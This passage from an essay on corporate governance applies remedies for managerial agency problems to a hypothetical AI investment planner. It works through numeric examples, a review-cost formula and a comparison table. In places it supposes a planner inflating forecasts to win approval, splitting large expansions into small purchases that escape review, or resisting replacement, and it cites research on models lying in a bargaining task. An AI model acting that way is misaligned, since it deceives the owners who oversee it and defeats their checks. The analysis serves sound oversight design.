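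The threat may still work on the people around the planner. Shareholders can dismiss an executive who gives a planner a foolish mandate. Kolt also cites an argument that AI companies may be very sensitive to reputational damage. That could give them a reason to fix a planner known for wasting customers' money, even if the planner has no reputation to protect.

### Pay and shares

Giving an AI planner 20% of the company's shares would not change its behavior unless it valued them. Darapaneni and colleagues therefore conclude that incentive pay has no influence on an AI agent.

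Developers could perhaps train a planner to value its own money. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that this would artificially create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve. Such a planner would have a reason to favour deals that pay it well.

*Teaming Up with AI* (2026) takes a more favourable view of pay. It argues that economists can reasonably model an AI agent as maximising what the user pays minus the cost of doing the work, so paying for results should make it try harder. But this depends partly on treating the agent and the company that provides it as the same thing. The provider wants money, and it may train its priorities into the agent or design the agent around them.

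Paying the provider for results might therefore help, but the owner would still have to decide which results to pay for. In the three-project example, a provider that receives 10% of the extra revenue earns 3 a year from project C and only 2 from project A. It would have a reason to supply a planner that buys revenue, just as an executive whose bonus rewards growth has a reason to buy it.

*Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) offers some direct evidence on how AI agents react to personal rewards. The study gave agents audit work and sent them messages that pushed them to change an estimate. When a message also hinted at a career benefit, the agents didn't give way more in any of the 12 settings tested. In 11 of those settings, the agents were more likely to escalate the matter than after a neutral message of similar length. The hints also contained praise, which may explain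 part of the result for some models.

So the agents noticed the offer but seem to have treated it as a warning sign, as a good auditor should when offered an improper inducement. We can't infer from this how they would respond to a legitimate bonus from the owner.

The closest counterparts to pay are the reward developers use in training and the objective the owner writes. The planner doesn't earn or spend either of them, but whoever sets them can make the same mistake as a board that rewards revenue. A board can read its chief executive's whole contract, but the owner of a planner usually writes only the objective and may know little about what the training rewarded.

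### Product competition

Competition can restrain a company whatever its managers are like, because a company that wastes enough money eventually fails. Arbel and colleagues expect this to happen to badly governed AI-run companies, which would waste their resources, lose to competitors and run out of money and computing power. The companies left would be those whose agents work towards a coherent set of goals.

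But a coherent goal may not be the owner's goal. In the earlier example based on Marris's theory, the company that grew at 6% a year was worth 50 less to its owners than it could have been, yet it earned a normal return and could carry on forever. Competition removes companies that lose money, so a company that makes steady profits can survive even if it reinvests too much of them.

Competition might even favour companies that grow for the sake of growing. Hadfield and Koh describe a theoretical model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which machines can produce either goods for people or more machines. Some machines tend to multiply faster than the rest, and the market can't perfectly tell them apart. The faster-multiplying machines take over until the whole economy consists of AI producing more AI, and people consume nothing. The result is extreme and the model is simple, but it is a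 good reason not to assume that whatever survives competition must be serving its owners.

Competition may also weaken if AI systems set prices. Hadfield and Koh review experiments in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and cite evidence from German petrol stations after algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017. One explanation is that the algorithms try too few alternatives while learning, since making them explore more brings prices back down. Higher prices would leave each company with more spare cash, which was Jensen's original concern.

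Another problem is that rival companies may use the same planner. If they all overestimate the same kind of project, funding it puts none of them at a disadvantage to the others. An owner could imitate competition by giving two planners separate budgets and moving money to the one that earns more, but the same problem would arise if both were copies of one model.

### Approval by the owner

Rejecting project C raised the owner's gain from 11 to 23, which no budget could do. For the rejection to work, the planner only had to be unable to go ahead without approval, whether or not it feared the owner or agreed with the decision.

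But the owner needs to know that C is worth 18, and the planner may be the one supplying the estimate. If it reports that C is worth 35, the owner will approve all three projects and gain 11 again. The overestimate could be an honest mistake or, as with some division managers, a way to win approval.

Independent estimates would solve this, but they cost money. In the example, they can add at most 12 to the owner's gain, so checking all three projects is worthwhile only if it costs less than 4 per project. Having another AI system do the checking might be cheaper. Kolt considers AI monitors promising because they can keep up with other AI agents, but the monitors are open to the same risks. A second copy of the planner may well repeat its mistakes. Dai and colleagues found that models acting as chief executive sometimes let a single adviser dominate their decisions. If the planner is that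 adviser, the second model's approval adds little evidence that the planner's estimates are right.

The owner must also decide how much to review. Darapaneni and colleagues suggest a simple model of the trade-off. Let a be the share of the planner's actions that nobody reviews, c the cost of one review, h the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β a measure of how much errors spread when other actions also go unreviewed. The average cost per action is:

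c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

If h is less than c, the owner minimizes the cost by leaving a share a = (c − h)/(2βh) of actions unreviewed, or all of them if the formula gives more than 1. Suppose a review costs 10 and β is 1.5. If an unreviewed action does harm of 3 on average, the owner should leave about 78% of actions unreviewed. If the harm is 8, the share falls to about 8%. Once the harm reaches 10, the owner should review everything.

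Nobody has measured these quantities for a real planner, as Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge. Still, the model supports companies' existing practice of letting small spending through and examining large projects. It also suggests reviewing more when one mistake can affect many later decisions.

A limit on individual purchases doesn't limit their total, so the owner needs to look at the total as well. The purchasing agent in Darapaneni and colleagues' example placed forty bad orders without exceeding its limit on any of them. American buyers avoided shareholder votes by changing how they paid. A planner might similarly split a large expansion into small purchases, perhaps without intending to avoid review, because small purchases go through faster.

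The owner also has a more basic decision to approve, the mandate itself. A 2019 post on Oxford Law Blogs predicted that properly programmed management software would drastically reduce agency costs and could make the board's monitoring of managers obsolete. The planner in the example is a counterexample, because it follows its instruction perfectly and still wastes money on C. *Self-Driving Corporations?* is more convincing on this point. It also predicts that ordinary agency problems will become less important, but argues that choosing the algorithm's goal will then become the central question of corporate governance.

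### Separate accounts for each activity

Projects A, B and C together cost 100 and are worth 111, so an owner who sees only the totals will think the planner is doing well. The owner would need to see each project separately to notice that C cost 30 and is worth 18. Shareholders had the same problem when American multinationals stopped reporting the profits of their foreign businesses.

Disclosure restrains human managers partly because they don't want a bad result to damage their reputation or get them fired. A planner may not respond to either threat, so knowing that somebody will see the figures may not change what it does. The owner can still use the figures to reject the next project like C. In Kolt's terms, monitoring identifies problems but doesn't penalise or prevent them.

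A planner's purchases are easier to track than a human manager's, because software can record every one at very little cost. It is harder to read the records before the planner spends more money.

The planner may also influence how the accounts group its activities. If it reports A and C as one project, the combination costs 70 and is worth 78, so an owner who approves only whole projects will approve it without seeing C separately. Combining them may be justified, for instance if A doesn't work without C. But then A isn't worth 60 by itself, and someone other than the planner should check that.

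Kolt suggests that the law could presume an AI agent to be disloyal until it explains how its actions serve the user. Requiring an explanation might expose some bad projects, but a capable planner can write a persuasive case for almost anything. The amounts it spent and received are better evidence than its explanation, especially if the figures come from the bank.

### A capital charge in the target

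The owner could also change the planner's objective. A capital charge works on a human manager by reducing a bonus, so the manager has to want the bonus. With a planner, the owner can write the charge directly into the objective, and the charge works as long as the planner pursues that objective and calculates correctly.

*Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) makes a similar proposal for AI systems in general. It argues that a good institution changes the consequences of people's choices rather than what they want, as property rights make theft a worse option than trade. Designers could likewise change the consequences for the parts of an AI system, without trying to make them "want" to be aligned.

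The effect of the charge depends on what the owner subtracts it from. Suppose the target stays at revenue, and the owner subtracts a yearly charge of r for every unit of money the planner uses. The planner will fund a project if its revenue is more than r times its cost. It therefore rejects A once r reaches 0.5, B once r reaches about 0.83, and C only once r reaches 1. Any charge high enough to stop C, the bad project, also stops both good ones.

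The owner has to replace revenue with profit before subtracting the charge, which turns the target into residual income. A project's discounted residual income, summed over its whole life, equals its net present value. A planner that maximises this total will fund A and B, reject C and leave 30 unspent. The owner gains 23 without reviewing anything.

This assumes that the planner responds to a penalty in its target, and some evidence suggests that capable models do. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) tested six models in six tasks. In a bargaining task, the researchers subtracted an expected penalty for lying from the model's score. When the penalty was high enough to make lying unprofitable, the five models that reason before answering almost stopped lying. The sixth, Llama 3.3 70B, barely changed.

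In four of the other tasks, the researchers only stated or stressed a goal that the model already had, and this made little difference. The average effect of incentives in these tasks was between 0.010 and 0.079 on the study's standardised scale, compared with 0.250 in the bargaining task. The researchers conclude that an incentive has to be part of the task's structure to change behaviour. If they are right, telling a planner to "be careful with capital" will change its behaviour much less than subtracting a charge from its score.

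The contrast may be smaller than it looks. The researchers warn that effect sizes can't be compared directly across tasks. Repeating a goal to people who already have it might not change their behaviour much either. None of the tasks involved investment. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) comes closer, with 304 tasks in which actions have a price and a good agent should stop spending when it can't find an answer. Researchers could test a capital charge in a similar way.

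A capital charge corrects an instruction that rewards size, but it doesn't correct forecasts that are too high. A planner that responds perfectly to the charge will still fund C if it believes C is worth 35. The charge also may not fully override training that rewarded revenue.

The owner must also say what period the target covers. Yearly targets are biased against slow projects, but this should be easier to fix in a planner than in a manager, because the owner can score the planner on a project's whole life without holding back anyone's bonus. The charge should also cover rented equipment and computing power. Otherwise the planner can avoid it by renting what it would have bought.

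The table compares the remedies. Most of the judgements in it are inferences from the evidence on human managers.

| Remedy | What it needs from the agent | Does an AI planner have it? | Form it would take | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing surplus cash | Nothing | Not needed | A smaller budget or automatic payouts | The planner drops good projects and keeps bad ones |
| Threat of bankruptcy | A reason to keep the company alive | Only if its goal depends on the company's survival | A loan with fixed payments | Gambling with lenders' money, or hoarding cash |
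| Threat of replacement | Fear of dismissal | Doubtful, and risky to encourage | Switching to another model | The planner resists, or its successor follows the same mandate |
| Pay and shares | A desire for personal wealth | Probably not | A training reward, a written objective, or payment to the provider | It rewards revenue instead of value |
| Product competition | Nothing, if wasteful companies fail | Not needed | Rival companies or rival planners | Rivals collude or share the same errors, or growth itself helps a company survive |
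| Owner approval | Honest and accurate estimates, unless the owner has independent ones | Not reliably | Approval of the mandate and of large projects | Inflated forecasts, or large plans split into small purchases |
| Disclosure by activity | Concern for reputation to deter waste, but nothing to reveal it | Concern for reputation is doubtful | Separate accounts for each project | Bad projects hide behind good ones, or nobody acts in time |
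| Capital charge | Pursuit of the stated target, and good forecasts | The first seems likely in capable models, the second less so | Profit minus a charge for all the capital used | Overestimated projects, too short a period, or a charge subtracted from revenue |
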